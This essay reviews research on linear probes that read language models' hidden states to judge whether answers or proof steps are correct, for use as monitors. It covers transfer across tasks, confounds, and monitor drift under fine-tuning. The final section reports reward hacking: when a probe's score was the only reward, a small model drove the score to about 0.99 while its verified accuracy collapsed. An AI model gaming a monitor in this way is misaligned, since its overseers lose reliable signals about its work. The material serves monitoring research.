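The trivia probe is close to chance on word problems, although a probe trained on GSM8K finds some signal. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent factual and arithmetic correctness along different directions. The results on simple arithmetic don't fit this well, because on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?", the trivia probe separates the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong about as well as it does for questions about cities.

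More likely, the probe fails when the answer takes several steps. Llama-3.3-70B solved only 36% of the GSM8K problems in this experiment, which suggests that the models answered without writing out their working. At the end of the question, a model's internal state may be a fair indicator of whether it can recall a city but a poor indicator of whether a calculation it hasn't started will be correct.

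The choice of layer also matters. The researchers picked each model's layer using trivia questions. When they used GSM8K labels instead, the trivia probe's AUROC on GSM8K rose to between 0.55 and 0.68. In Llama-3.3-70B, the best layer was 32 for word problems and 76 for trivia. Making this correction requires labels for the new task.

A probe's threshold may not carry over to a new task even when its ranking of answers does. For Ministral-8B, the trivia probe has an AUROC of 0.84 on cities, but its accuracy is 50.0%, the same as guessing. Azizian and colleagues mapped the hidden states and found that most tasks form separate clusters, with the difference between tasks more visible than the difference between right and wrong answers. This may explain why the threshold fails. In the two-dimensional example, if a new task shifts every hidden state by (3, 0), A's probe keeps the answers in the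 same order but scores them all high enough to pass a fixed threshold.

The comparison with the text baseline is one of the better arguments for using internal states at all. In five of the six models, the baseline beat the probe on trivia, the task on which both had trained. On new tasks it usually did worse than the probe, and on simple arithmetic it was at or below chance in all but one model. An advantage for internal states that is small or absent within one task, as in Subhnil and colleagues' experiments, can therefore become substantial when the task changes.

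### Counting steps instead of subjects

Poulis and colleagues separate subject from difficulty more directly. Besides the statements about cities, they used equations with one, two or three operations, such as 37 + 15 = 52. The answers in the false equations were off by at most 10, so their rough size wouldn't reveal the error. Here the model reads a finished claim, which is closer to checking a proof than predicting its own success is.

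At layer 25 of 32, a probe trained on one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 across three kinds of factual statement on topics such as geography: simple ones, negated ones and pairs joined by "and". When the model was first prompted to assess the statement, the average rose to 1.0. The probe's performance dropped markedly on equations with two operations, to below its level on the factual statements, and dropped further on equations with three.

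This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that mathematics has its own isolated signal for correctness. The drop seems to occur when the model has to compute and hold intermediate results. But some of the hard tasks have little signal to transfer. With one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three-operation equations reached only 0.59 on them. The five-city task is the clearest failure of transfer because a probe trained on that task reached 0.82.

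Difficulty can't be the full explanation because, as Poulis and colleagues acknowledge, the harder statements are also longer. It also doesn't explain why BioASQ, whose questions are about biology and need not involve long calculations, stayed isolated in Azizian's experiments.

How well a correctness probe transfers to proofs depends a good deal on whether the model has to do the intermediate steps without writing them down. A written proof states many of its intermediate results. Zhang and colleagues' probes were applied to written-out solutions, which may be why they lost so little performance when moved between GSM8K and MATH, though they predicted whether final answers were correct and not whether steps were valid.

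### From simple statements to negation and questions

A probe that followed logic should stay accurate when the logical form of a statement changes. If it is trained on true statements like "Paris is in France", it should also classify "Paris is not in Australia" as true. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight Llama models in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, including animals, chemical elements and inventors, and applied them to the negated versions.

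The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, their test was lenient because they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

The layer they used may also explain some of the failures. They read Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. Poulis and colleagues tracked a probe through every layer of the instruction-tuned version of the same model. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on simple statements about cities was almost perfect on those statements but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. It ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones, as in the third row of the two-dimensional example.

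This would happen if the early layers recorded whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the rest of the sentence. "Paris" and "France" belong together, which makes "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is not in France" false. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the difference between true and false statements followed a direction that flips under negation and how much followed one that doesn't. At layer 7, the direction that flips accounted for about 38% and the other for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the direction that doesn't flip had the larger share. Bao and colleagues had therefore read the model where the two shares were still about equal.

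Bao and colleagues' probes also transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", and to question answering. The team trained other probes on about 4,000 question–answer pairs from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and tested them on the rest. Most surprisingly, these probes generally did worse on MMLU than the ones trained on simple statements.

They also used a probe to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct, compared with 55.3% of all answers. These figures imply that it accepted about 93% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. The probe had clearly learned something that applies to trivia questions, but it accepted far too many wrong answers to serve as a checker.

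### Judging evidence outside mathematics

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) reports the closest experiment to judging an argument outside mathematics. The researchers built workplace message threads in which four sources estimate the same quantity and often disagree. The topics were customer retention, the return on advertising, and the prevalence of a disease. One source, an analyst, describes a method and reports statistics, and the researchers introduced two kinds of fault into that message.

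In the first, the numbers are impossible. The analyst on customer retention reports 75% from a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. The usual formula gives a margin of

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2400) ≈ 0.017,

or an interval from about 73.3% to 76.7%, more than fifty times as wide. The advertising analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment that compared 7 regions with 7 others. There are 3,432 ways to choose 7 regions from 14, so the smallest p-value such a test can produce is 1/3432, about 0.0003. The disease estimate comes with a correlation higher than its measurements could support.

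In the second kind of fault, the analyst uses real statistical terms, but they belong to a procedure that doesn't suit the question.

Pradhan and Goley built a probe for each fault by subtracting averages. They trained it on one topic, tested it on another, and averaged the AUROC over all six combinations. They did this in two models with 32 billion parameters:

| Probe | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B-Think |
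|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable method, in a thread | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Impossible numbers, in a thread | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Impossible numbers, claim shown alone | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The numbers probe scored near chance on a new topic when the model read the whole thread, and a nonlinear probe did no better. Scores within a single topic can be far higher, such as 0.995 on customer retention in OLMo. That probe may have learned how the impossible interval is written, since Pradhan and Goley link some of the customer-retention results to distinctive digits.

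The last row differs from the published averages, 0.87 and 0.88, because it averages the raw AUROC scores. Pradhan and Goley instead measure "separability", which counts an AUROC of 0 as highly as an AUROC of 1. In Qwen, a probe trained on disease prevalence scored 0.00 on both of the other topics, so it ranked every impossible claim on the wrong side of every valid one. Reversing the probe's scores would fix this, but you would need labels for the new topic to know that they should be reversed.

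Even the separation between valid and impossible claims may have little to do with validity. The claims follow a few fixed templates, and within a topic the valid and impossible versions differ only in their statistics. Each version probably produces a tight cluster of hidden states. If so, almost any direction would place one cluster entirely above the other, and a score near either 0 or 1 could arise by chance.

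The method probe looks much better, and Pradhan and Goley checked several simple explanations for its performance. Messages with unsuitable methods were shorter, but the OLMo probe still averaged 0.79 after the researchers removed the direction associated with length. The faulty messages shared few words across topics. Technical terms couldn't explain the result either, because they were more common in the faulty messages on two topics and less common on the third.

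The experiment covers only three topics, though, so there are three pairs of directions to compare. If each pair agreed or disagreed at random, all three would agree one time in eight. Qwen's individual scores also range from 0.58 to 0.99, and the researchers chose layer 8 because transfer was highest there.

If the method signal is real, it indicates whether the described technique suits the problem. Pradhan and Goley call this "methodology-appropriateness" and explicitly avoid calling it validity. In a mathematical proof, a similar probe might detect techniques from the wrong field but miss a false inequality derived with the right ones.

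When asked to review the claim by itself, both models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Inside a thread, however, models gave an analyst with impossible statistics nearly as much weight as one with valid statistics. Perhaps they don't check the statistics unless someone asks, in which case a monitor reading the thread has no result to find. Asking first may not solve this, since the same review prompt also led the models to criticise every valid claim.

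### Is there a shared signal to find?

Most of these failures could occur because models have no general signal for correctness, so every task needs its own probe. Alternatively, a general signal may exist, but training a probe on one task doesn't favor that signal over other features that work equally well on the task. The early-layer probe on cities shows how this can happen. When all the training statements are affirmative, a feature that tracks whether the city and country belong together predicts truth perfectly.

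The explanations imply different results when a probe is trained on more varied tasks. A feature that works on only one task becomes less useful as the number of training tasks grows, so the probe should give more weight to a general signal, if one exists, and do better on a task it has never seen. If there is no such signal, adding tasks shouldn't help unless one of them resembles the new task.

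Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of their seven datasets and tested it on the seventh. It did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh, whichever dataset they left out. A monitor made of 16 small neural networks and a gate that chose between them was no better. They then used labels from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted sum of the other six probes, but this also did worse than the probe trained on the seventh. A weighted sum should have brought out a common signal if each of the six probes had contained a good share of it.

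A single probe trained on all seven datasets came close to the seven specialised ones. One direction can combine several separate signals, so this result isn't evidence that the tasks share a signal. For example, if correctness on task A appears only in the first entry of the hidden state and correctness on task B only in the second, the probe (1, 1) works on both tasks but is useless on a task that uses the third entry. In fact, adding up the seven separately trained probes worked about as well as training one on all the data.

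However, six datasets may be too few. Poulis and colleagues cite *On the universal truthfulness hyperplane inside LLMs* (2024), in which Junteng Liu and colleagues found that probes trained on one task fail on others, but that training on more than 40 datasets improves transfer. This favours the second explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because a collection of 40 datasets is also more likely to include one that closely resembles the test task. A stricter experiment would exclude every dataset of one kind from training, such as those that involve calculation, and then test the probe on that kind.

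The MMLU result also favours a shared signal, since a probe trained on other material would be unlikely to beat one trained on MMLU if the two tasks had nothing in common. The probe that transferred from one-step equations to geography favours it too. The five-city task and the impossible statistics are evidence against a shared signal, although in both cases the researchers trained on a single narrow task, where both explanations predict failure.

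It seems most likely that models of this size have a signal for the truth of simple claims that extends across topics, negation, some question answering and one-step arithmetic. These experiments found no signal that extends to claims requiring several reasoning steps the model doesn't write out, or to whether the evidence in an argument holds up. Poulis and colleagues mention a related proposal from *The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis* (Zhuofan Josh Ying and colleagues, 2026) that models encode truth in directions of varying generality.

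A user who can't get labels for a new task might try to compensate by setting a stricter threshold. Azizian and colleagues tested this with conformal prediction, a method that uses labelled data to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. They aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on a dataset that the probe had never seen:

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
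|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 34% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 56% |
| Version designed for several tasks | 9% | 24% |

The guarantee applies only when the new data resemble the data used to set the threshold, and here they don't. With the standard method, the share of wrong answers the probe accepted met the target on average, but it was 47% or more in the worst fifth of the tests. The version for several tasks lowered that figure to 23%, but it rejected three-quarters of the right answers. If half of all answers were right, about 73% of the answers this version accepted would be right.

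## Whether a probe reads the model's knowledge or features of the text

A probe that works across topics may still be detecting features of the text rather than the model's knowledge. Some questions are hard for everyone, and a probe that recognises them will predict a model's mistakes without measuring anything about the model itself. The case for using internal states is stronger if they contain information about the model's reliability that an outsider couldn't recover from the same text. Researchers call this privileged knowledge.

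### Two models reading the same question

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tests for privileged knowledge by changing which model the probe reads. Model A answers some questions, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong. They train one probe to predict these marks from A's hidden states at the end of the question, and another to predict the same marks from model B's hidden states. If A has privileged knowledge, the first probe should do better.

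The complication is that A and B usually succeed on the same questions. Here is an invented set of 1,000:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 400 | 100 |
| A wrong | 100 | 400 |

Three imaginary probes would get these AUROCs for predicting A's marks:

| What the probe detects | All 1,000 questions | The 200 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Whether A will be right, with 80% accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
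| Whether B will be right, without error | 0.80 | 0 |
| How hard the question is | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The second probe has no information specific to A, but it tracks B's success, which matches A's on 800 questions. On the disagreements, it ranks every question the wrong way round. The third probe labels a question easy if both models get it right and hard if both get it wrong, and it splits the disagreements evenly. The only probe with information specific to A ties for last on the full set but performs far better than the others on the disagreements.

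Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained their probes on all the questions but also tested them on the disagreements alone. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and an appendix adds the larger Qwen3-32B. Pairs of models agreed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. The table shows how far the probe on a model's own states beat the best probe on another model's, across the three smaller models and at each probe's best layer:

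| Dataset | Advantage, all questions | Advantage, disagreements | AUROC of own probe, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka (facts) | −0.011 to 0.011 | 0.033 to 0.065 | 0.55–0.58 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | −0.007 to 0.031 | 0.030 to 0.081 | 0.53–0.59 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | −0.012 to 0.024 | 0.031 to 0.042 | 0.53–0.58 |
| MATH | −0.010 to 0.004 | −0.007 to 0.011 | 0.46–0.73 |
| GSM1K (word problems) | −0.029 to −0.009 | −0.145 to −0.090 | 0.51–0.57 |

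The last column is approximate because it comes from rounded figures. The paper gives the advantage in AUROC, g, and the share of the other probe's shortfall from 1 that this advantage closes, s, so the other probe's AUROC is 1 − g/s. For Gemma on TriviaQA, g is 0.081 and s is 0.155, so the other probe's AUROC is about 0.48 and that of Gemma's own probe is about 0.56.

The factual advantage is statistically significant in eight of the nine cases, so the models seem to have some privileged knowledge of what they can recall. That knowledge is slight, since even the better probe performs close to chance on these questions. Part of the gap also comes from the other model's probe scoring below 0.5, as the second probe does in the invented example.

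Much of what the probes detect is the topic of the question. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a sentence that listed only its names and nouns. On the factual datasets and MATH, the probes kept between 54% and 76% of their above-chance performance.

In mathematics there is no sign of privileged knowledge. On the GSM1K questions where models disagreed, probes did clearly better with another model's states than with the model's own. However, each pair of smaller models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions, and the other model could be the 32-billion-parameter one.

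### Proofs have the evidence on the page

The mathematical result covers whether answers were correct, but the experiment did not test whether each step was valid. The probes read only the question, before the models wrote up to 2,048 tokens of working. The experiment suggests that, before a model starts a problem, its internal state predicts its success no better than another model's does.

Researchers also cannot rerun the test unchanged with validity labels. Two models can give different answers to a question, one right and one wrong, but whether a step in a given proof is valid does not depend on which model reads it. The set of disagreements is therefore empty. For the same reason, determining validity does not require the states of the model that wrote the proof.

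Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, come closer to testing validity. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a list of premises in English and a candidate conclusion. Half of the conclusions followed from the premises, and the other half contained a single edit that broke the inference. The model said "yes" to all 1,200, so its answers didn't distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. A linear probe on its hidden states separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.964 on argument structures that weren't in the probe's training data, compared with 0.759 for a measure of word overlap with the premises.

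But the information was also available outside Qwen's internal states. A probe on the states of Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model, scored 0.990 on the same conclusions. Qwen's output probabilities also contained the information. Qwen always gave "yes" a higher probability than "no", but by a smaller margin when the conclusion was invalid, and this margin alone had an AUROC of 0.887. In Qwen3-8B, the margin's AUROC was 0.980, within 0.01 of the probe's.

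For proofs, then, the argument for using hidden states has to be that they are a convenient record of how a capable model read the text and take little compute to obtain. It can't be that the model that wrote the proof knows things about it that other models don't, so the user may as well probe whichever available model reads proofs best. An exception might be a proof written after a long reasoning trace that the reading model never sees. The writing model's hidden states could then reflect an abandoned attempt to prove a lemma that the finished proof simply asserts, but none of these experiments tests this.

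### Perfect separation with two explanations

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of a probe whose success is hard to interpret. The study used 250 tasks from each of three datasets, with LogiQA representing deductive reasoning, ARC-Challenge inductive reasoning, and αNLI abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

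Every deductive task came from LogiQA, though, so a probe that detected LogiQA's formatting would also score 100%. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of factual knowledge. If the questions a model gets wrong are mostly about events after its training data ends, a correctness probe can succeed just by detecting that a question mentions 2025.

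Sahoo and colleagues tried to remove the format from the hidden states. They fitted a regression that predicts each state from the dataset it came from, the number of answer options and the length of the response, then subtracted the prediction. A new probe on the remainder was right about 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that format explains the whole separation.

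The test can't support that conclusion, because the dataset and the label are the same variable. Suppose the hidden states along some direction average 5 for LogiQA, 2 for ARC and 1 for αNLI. The regression predicts those averages, and subtracting them leaves all three groups with an average of 0. A linear probe can then barely tell the groups apart, whether the original difference came from formatting or from reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the procedure may remove genuine signal, and suggest regressing out only option count and length. The same procedure would remove most of any validity signal from Noël's Lean proofs, along with the human style, because authorship nearly coincides with validity in that dataset.

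The paper's check on option count also looks faulty. Only the αNLI tasks have two options, so a classifier given just the number of options should get about two-thirds right, but the paper reports 33.3%.

To test for a causal effect, the study added the direction from one group's average to another's to the hidden states while the model worked on tasks it had previously failed. The model solved 40.0% of them, compared with 31.7% for random directions of the same size. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) ≈ 0.286. With at most 15 tasks, the difference is about one task, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The study shows that its probe can't distinguish reasoning from format, which is reason enough to distrust the 100% result, but it leaves open whether the model represents kinds of reasoning.

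### What a probe trained on Lean labels would have to rule out

Regression can't separate two variables that always occur together, so the dataset has to include examples where one occurs without the other. Lean can label as many of these examples as needed.

Researchers testing a probe should first match the valid and invalid proofs by author. They can take a proof that Lean accepts, alter one step, and keep the altered version only if Lean rejects it for a logical error rather than a timeout. The valid version also needs a harmless edit, the control missing from Noël's test on damaged proofs, and the two versions should be equally long.

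The probe could still learn that certain words or orders of words tend to be wrong. The short proof of b ∧ a from earlier shows how to prevent this. Swapping its last two lines makes it invalid without changing its length or vocabulary. Adding a second theorem, a ∧ b, balances the set:

| | `exact hb`, then `exact ha` | `exact ha`, then `exact hb` |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem b ∧ a | Valid | Invalid |
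| Theorem a ∧ b | Invalid | Valid |

Each theorem and each script appears in a valid pair half the time. A classifier given only one of them scores 0.5, and so does one that adds a score for the theorem to a score for the script. To do better, a classifier has to relate the script to the theorem. Villuri and colleagues used a similar design for an exercise about an ant moving on a grid, in which every false endpoint was the true endpoint of another path. A probe given only the endpoint scored exactly 0.500.

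They also show why this balancing is necessary. On their logic problems, a probe scored 0.962 with the premises and 0.817 without them, so much of the apparent validity signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. When the false conclusions were negated sentences, the probe scored 0.933 from the conclusion alone. When they instead used the same words with the roles swapped, the score without premises fell to 0.592, while the score with premises was still 0.915. This last comparison is the best evidence here that hidden states can encode whether a conclusion follows. A Lean probe should likewise drop to chance when researchers hide the theorem.

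Paired proofs make it possible to check a probe for bugs. These models process text from left to right, so the hidden states before the altered step are identical in both versions, and a probe that scores them differently has a bug. After the altered step, a difference in scores may reflect how unlikely a token was. The baselines should therefore include the probability the model gave the token, along with a strong text reader, another model's hidden states and the model's own yes-or-no margin.

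Measuring how much hidden states add to these baselines is also useful. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) did this for two models, using information from their outputs as the baseline. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions, and by no more than 0.004 on a task where the baseline was already near its ceiling.

The test proofs should come from theorems and kinds of error absent from training. Planted errors may still be easier to detect than those a prover makes by itself, so the final test needs a single model's own proof attempts, with several valid and several invalid ones for each theorem.

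### The hidden awareness of errors

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim for privileged knowledge, arguing that models internally detect their own reasoning errors while expressing confidence in the result. Their linear probe uses the hidden state at a solution's last token to predict whether the final answer is wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, it had an AUROC of 0.956 on 200 unseen MATH problems. The model's stated confidence hardly differed, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. For the other four models with results on unseen problems, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.724 to 0.852.

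Some of the labels may not reflect reasoning errors. Qwen2.5-72B solved only 33% of the problems, compared with 53% for the 3B model. The output limit of 512 or 1,024 tokens may explain this strange result. A solution cut off before its answer presumably counts as wrong, and a probe at the last token could detect the cutoff without assessing the reasoning.

The evidence that the error isn't visible in the text comes from the first step of each solution, where the probe scored 0.787 and a classifier based on weighted word counts scored 0.590. This comparison is unfair because the hidden state reflects both the problem and the step, while the classifier was given only the step. Ashuach and colleagues' figures imply that the states of another model, given only the question, predict success on MATH with an AUROC of roughly 0.76 to 0.86. Problem difficulty alone could therefore account for the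 0.787. A stronger text classifier might also close the gap. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a language model fine-tuned to predict correctness from the visible text did about as well across questions as the probe.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) adds another ambiguity. A probe applied partway through a solution may detect the answer the text is about to mention, which can differ from the model's final answer.

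In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues controlled for difficulty by sampling five solutions to each of 50 problems and comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Wrong solutions got higher error scores in the four standard models tested, with effect sizes from 0.13 to 0.69, or AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69 if the scores are normally distributed. In a reasoning model, wrong solutions scored slightly lower. Each comparison used 13 to 24 problems. So the probes probably detect something about the individual solution, but far less than 0.956 suggests. Only this smaller signal would help someone choose between two proofs of the same theorem.

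### Whether the model has to use the signal

The phrase "diagnostic, not causal" in the paper's subtitle refers to four attempts to use the signal to improve answers, only some of which provide evidence about causation.

- Subtracting the probe's direction from the hidden states during generation changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- Picking the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 gave the 3B model 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for a majority vote.
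- Asking for a revision lowered accuracy by 3 points. Even when the researchers asked only after answers they knew to be wrong, accuracy rose by just 1 point.
- Replacing hidden states with those from a correct solution cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and a half-and-half blend cut it to zero.

The second failure is evidence against the diagnosis itself, since choosing the best solution requires only accurate scores. The third depends on whether the model can repair an error once someone points it out. The fourth mostly shows that inserting states from another text disrupts the model. When the researchers subtracted the error direction in the same set of tests, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 33% to 47%, but judging from the percentages, there were probably about 15 problems, so the gain would be two correct answers. The experiments don't establish that the signal has a causal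 role, but they are too small and too crude to rule one out.

A monitor that only reads a model's internal states doesn't need a signal that affects the model's output, so a probe can flag an invalid step even if the model went on to ignore it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, for example, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result in multi-step arithmetic problems and trained probes to detect it in five model set-ups. The AUROC was above 0.98 in all five, and it stayed above 0.91 for kinds of error that the probes hadn't been trained on. The same probes were at chance, between 0.47 and 0.53, at predicting which planted errors would spoil the final answer.

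That result is disappointing for predicting failure but more relevant to checking proofs, where the goal is closer to detecting the error itself. Still, the detection may be shallower than it looks. Most of the signal appeared in the first layer, which is early for a model to have redone a percentage or interest calculation, and Goel and colleagues didn't compare the probe with a classifier that takes the numbers as input. The problems came from 12 templates with fixed sets of inputs, so the probe may have detected some wrong values only because they were unfamiliar.

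If the model is later trained on the monitor's scores, it matters more whether the model's reasoning depends on the signal the probe reads. If it does, removing the signal should make the reasoning worse, which makes training somewhat more likely to preserve it. Training can remove an unused signal without hurting the model's performance.

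## A correctness probe used to select answers and then as a reward

An experiment that trains a model on a probe's score needs an independent check on whether the model's answers are still right. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) had such a check in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* because a short program can mark their arithmetic puzzles exactly. They first used a probe to choose among a model's answers, then used the same probe as the reward. Their paper is a student project for a Stanford course and has not been peer reviewed. They ran the reward experiments only on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, with one run from each of two starting points.

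### Countdown and its verifier

A Countdown problem gives three or four whole numbers and a target. The model must write an expression that uses each number exactly once and equals the target. For the numbers 97, 11 and 46 and the target 62, a correct answer is 97 − 46 + 11. The verifier evaluates the expression and awards 1 if it is right, 0.1 if it is wrong but readable, and 0 otherwise.

The starting model had already learned the format from worked examples. Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained it on the verifier's scores for 100 steps with a method called RLOO. For each problem, the model writes a group of G solutions, and solution i gets the advantage

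A_i = r_i − (sum of the other solutions' rewards) / (G − 1).

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one of four solutions is right and three are wrong but readable, the right one has an advantage of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and each wrong one has an advantage of 0.1 − 1.2/3 = −0.3. This training raised the accuracy of the model's first answer from 29.0% to 55.0%.

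The probe is linear and uses the hidden state at layer 16, at the marker that ends the model's reasoning, to predict whether the answer that follows will be right. On unseen problems, its AUROC was 0.912 before the verifier training and 0.982 after, according to the abstract (the results table has 0.904 and 0.980). The probe reached 0.974 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Problem difficulty doesn't explain these scores. Among solutions to the same problem, the average AUROC was 0.927 after training, far above the 0.54 to 0.69 implied by Yuan and colleagues' same-problem comparisons. Countdown is probably an easier case for a probe, though, because by the end of its working the model has often either written an expression that equals the target or stopped trying new ones. A program that evaluated the last expression in the working might do as well as the probe, and Yeung and Ramaswamy report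 no text baseline.

They did look for knowledge that the model's final answer doesn't reflect. During evaluation the model often gave several answers in a row, and in 490 solutions the first was right and the last wrong. For the numbers 76, 61, 49 and 62 and the target 96, it first wrote 62 + 61 − 76 + 49, which is correct, and then 76 × 61 / 49, which is about 94.6. A second probe, which reads the start of each answer, gave the right first answers an average score of 0.856 and the wrong last ones 0.154. If the model still represented that it had already solved the problem, this probe didn't detect it.

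### Choosing answers with the probe

In the first set of experiments the probe only scored finished solutions, and the model didn't change:

| How the verifier-trained model answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First solution, no probe | 54.9% |
| Highest-scoring of 16 solutions | 67.0% |
| New solutions until one passes 0.95 (6.3 on average) | 67.5% |
| Only when the score passes 0.86 (about 50% of the time) | 98.0% |
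| Only when the score passes 0.98 (about 33% of the time) | 99.2% |

Abstention, or declining to answer when the probe's score is low, gives the most impressive result. If the model answers half the time and is right in 98% of those cases, it gives 49 right answers and 1 wrong one per 100 solutions. Without the probe, it would give about 55 right and 45 wrong, so the threshold keeps roughly nine-tenths of the right answers and lets through about one in 45 of the wrong ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 93% of the time when it also answered half the time.

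Abstention can also help with a much weaker probe. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) used a probe with an AUROC of 0.716 on answers to medical questions. Dropping the 40% of answers it scored lowest raised accuracy from 50% to 64%.

Picking the best of 16 solutions with the probe gained 12.1 points, less than one might expect from an AUROC of 0.98. On a hard problem there may be one right solution and 15 wrong ones, and the right one has to outscore them all. If it beat each with probability 0.927 and the comparisons were independent, it would score highest only 0.927¹⁵ ≈ 32% of the time. All 15 comparisons involve the same right solution, so they aren't independent, and the real figure is likely higher. The calculation still shows why selecting the best solution is harder for a probe than ranking pairs.

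Selecting answers on Countdown doesn't require a probe. The verifier can check all 16 solutions with very little computation and return a correct one if any exists, which seems to be the case for about 83% of the problems.

### What ordinary training does to a probe

The verifier training in these experiments did not use the probe, but it changed the hidden states that the probe reads. In this case, the probe's performance suffered only slightly. A probe fitted before training and applied unchanged afterwards had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.982 for one fitted on the new states.

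Longer training can do more harm. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a 7-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. Their probe identifies which of several words the prompt had paired with a given name, not whether an answer is correct. The accuracy of a probe frozen at the start fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while the accuracy of one refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%. Part of the loss therefore came from the frozen probe no longer matching the model's states.

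Other measurements give mixed evidence on whether a probe survives reinforcement learning. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports an average cosine of only about 0.45 between directions extracted before and after training. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a correctness probe in an image-generating model scored between 0.80 and 0.82 both before and after training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked interpretable features through training and found that the largest shift rose from 0.013 in early layers to 0.060 near the output, so a probe in a middle layer probably lasts longer than one at the end.

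A probe can still work after the direction it was trained on has rotated. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to models built from those bases. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. If rotation were the only change, a probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between the two groups, about 0.82 at 35°, which is enough to preserve most of the ranking. Tsatsos excluded models trained by reinforcement learning alone because their hidden states were almost identical to the originals, with cosines of at least 0.9998, so they couldn't be used to test whether probes transfer after rotation.

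*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reaches a similar view for fine-tuning, where frozen monitors often lose accuracy because the signal moves rather than vanishes. It recommends checking every monitor again after the weights change. Sometimes a monitor can be repaired by realigning it without labels, but otherwise someone has to collect new ones. Labels are easy to get for Countdown or Lean, but not in domains where answers can't be checked.

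### The probe as the only reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy then replaced the verifier's reward with the probe's score. They kept the probe's weights fixed and took the hidden states from a copy of the model that they refreshed as training went on. The verifier still marked every solution, but only for the record. One run started from the verifier-trained model, and the other from the model before that training:

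| Step | Verifier-trained start: probe | Verifier | Earlier start: probe | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.863 | 0.190 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.957 | 0.215 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.990 | 0.166 |

By the end of both runs, the probe gave nearly every solution a score close to 1, but most of the solutions were wrong. In the first run, the probe's and verifier's scores stayed fairly close for about 30 steps before diverging. In the second, the verifier's score was already falling at step 20.

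The abstract reports losses of 25 and 22 points, but these come from different measurements. The 25 is the fall from 0.572 to 0.321 in one run's training record. The 22 is the fall in first-answer accuracy on unseen problems in the other run, from 29.0% to 7.3%. By that measure, the first run lost 31 points, from 55.0% to 23.6%. Yeung and Ramaswamy call the values in the training record accuracy, but they are probably the verifier's average award. If 7.3% of answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0.1 for being readable, the average is 0.166, which matches the last entry in the table.

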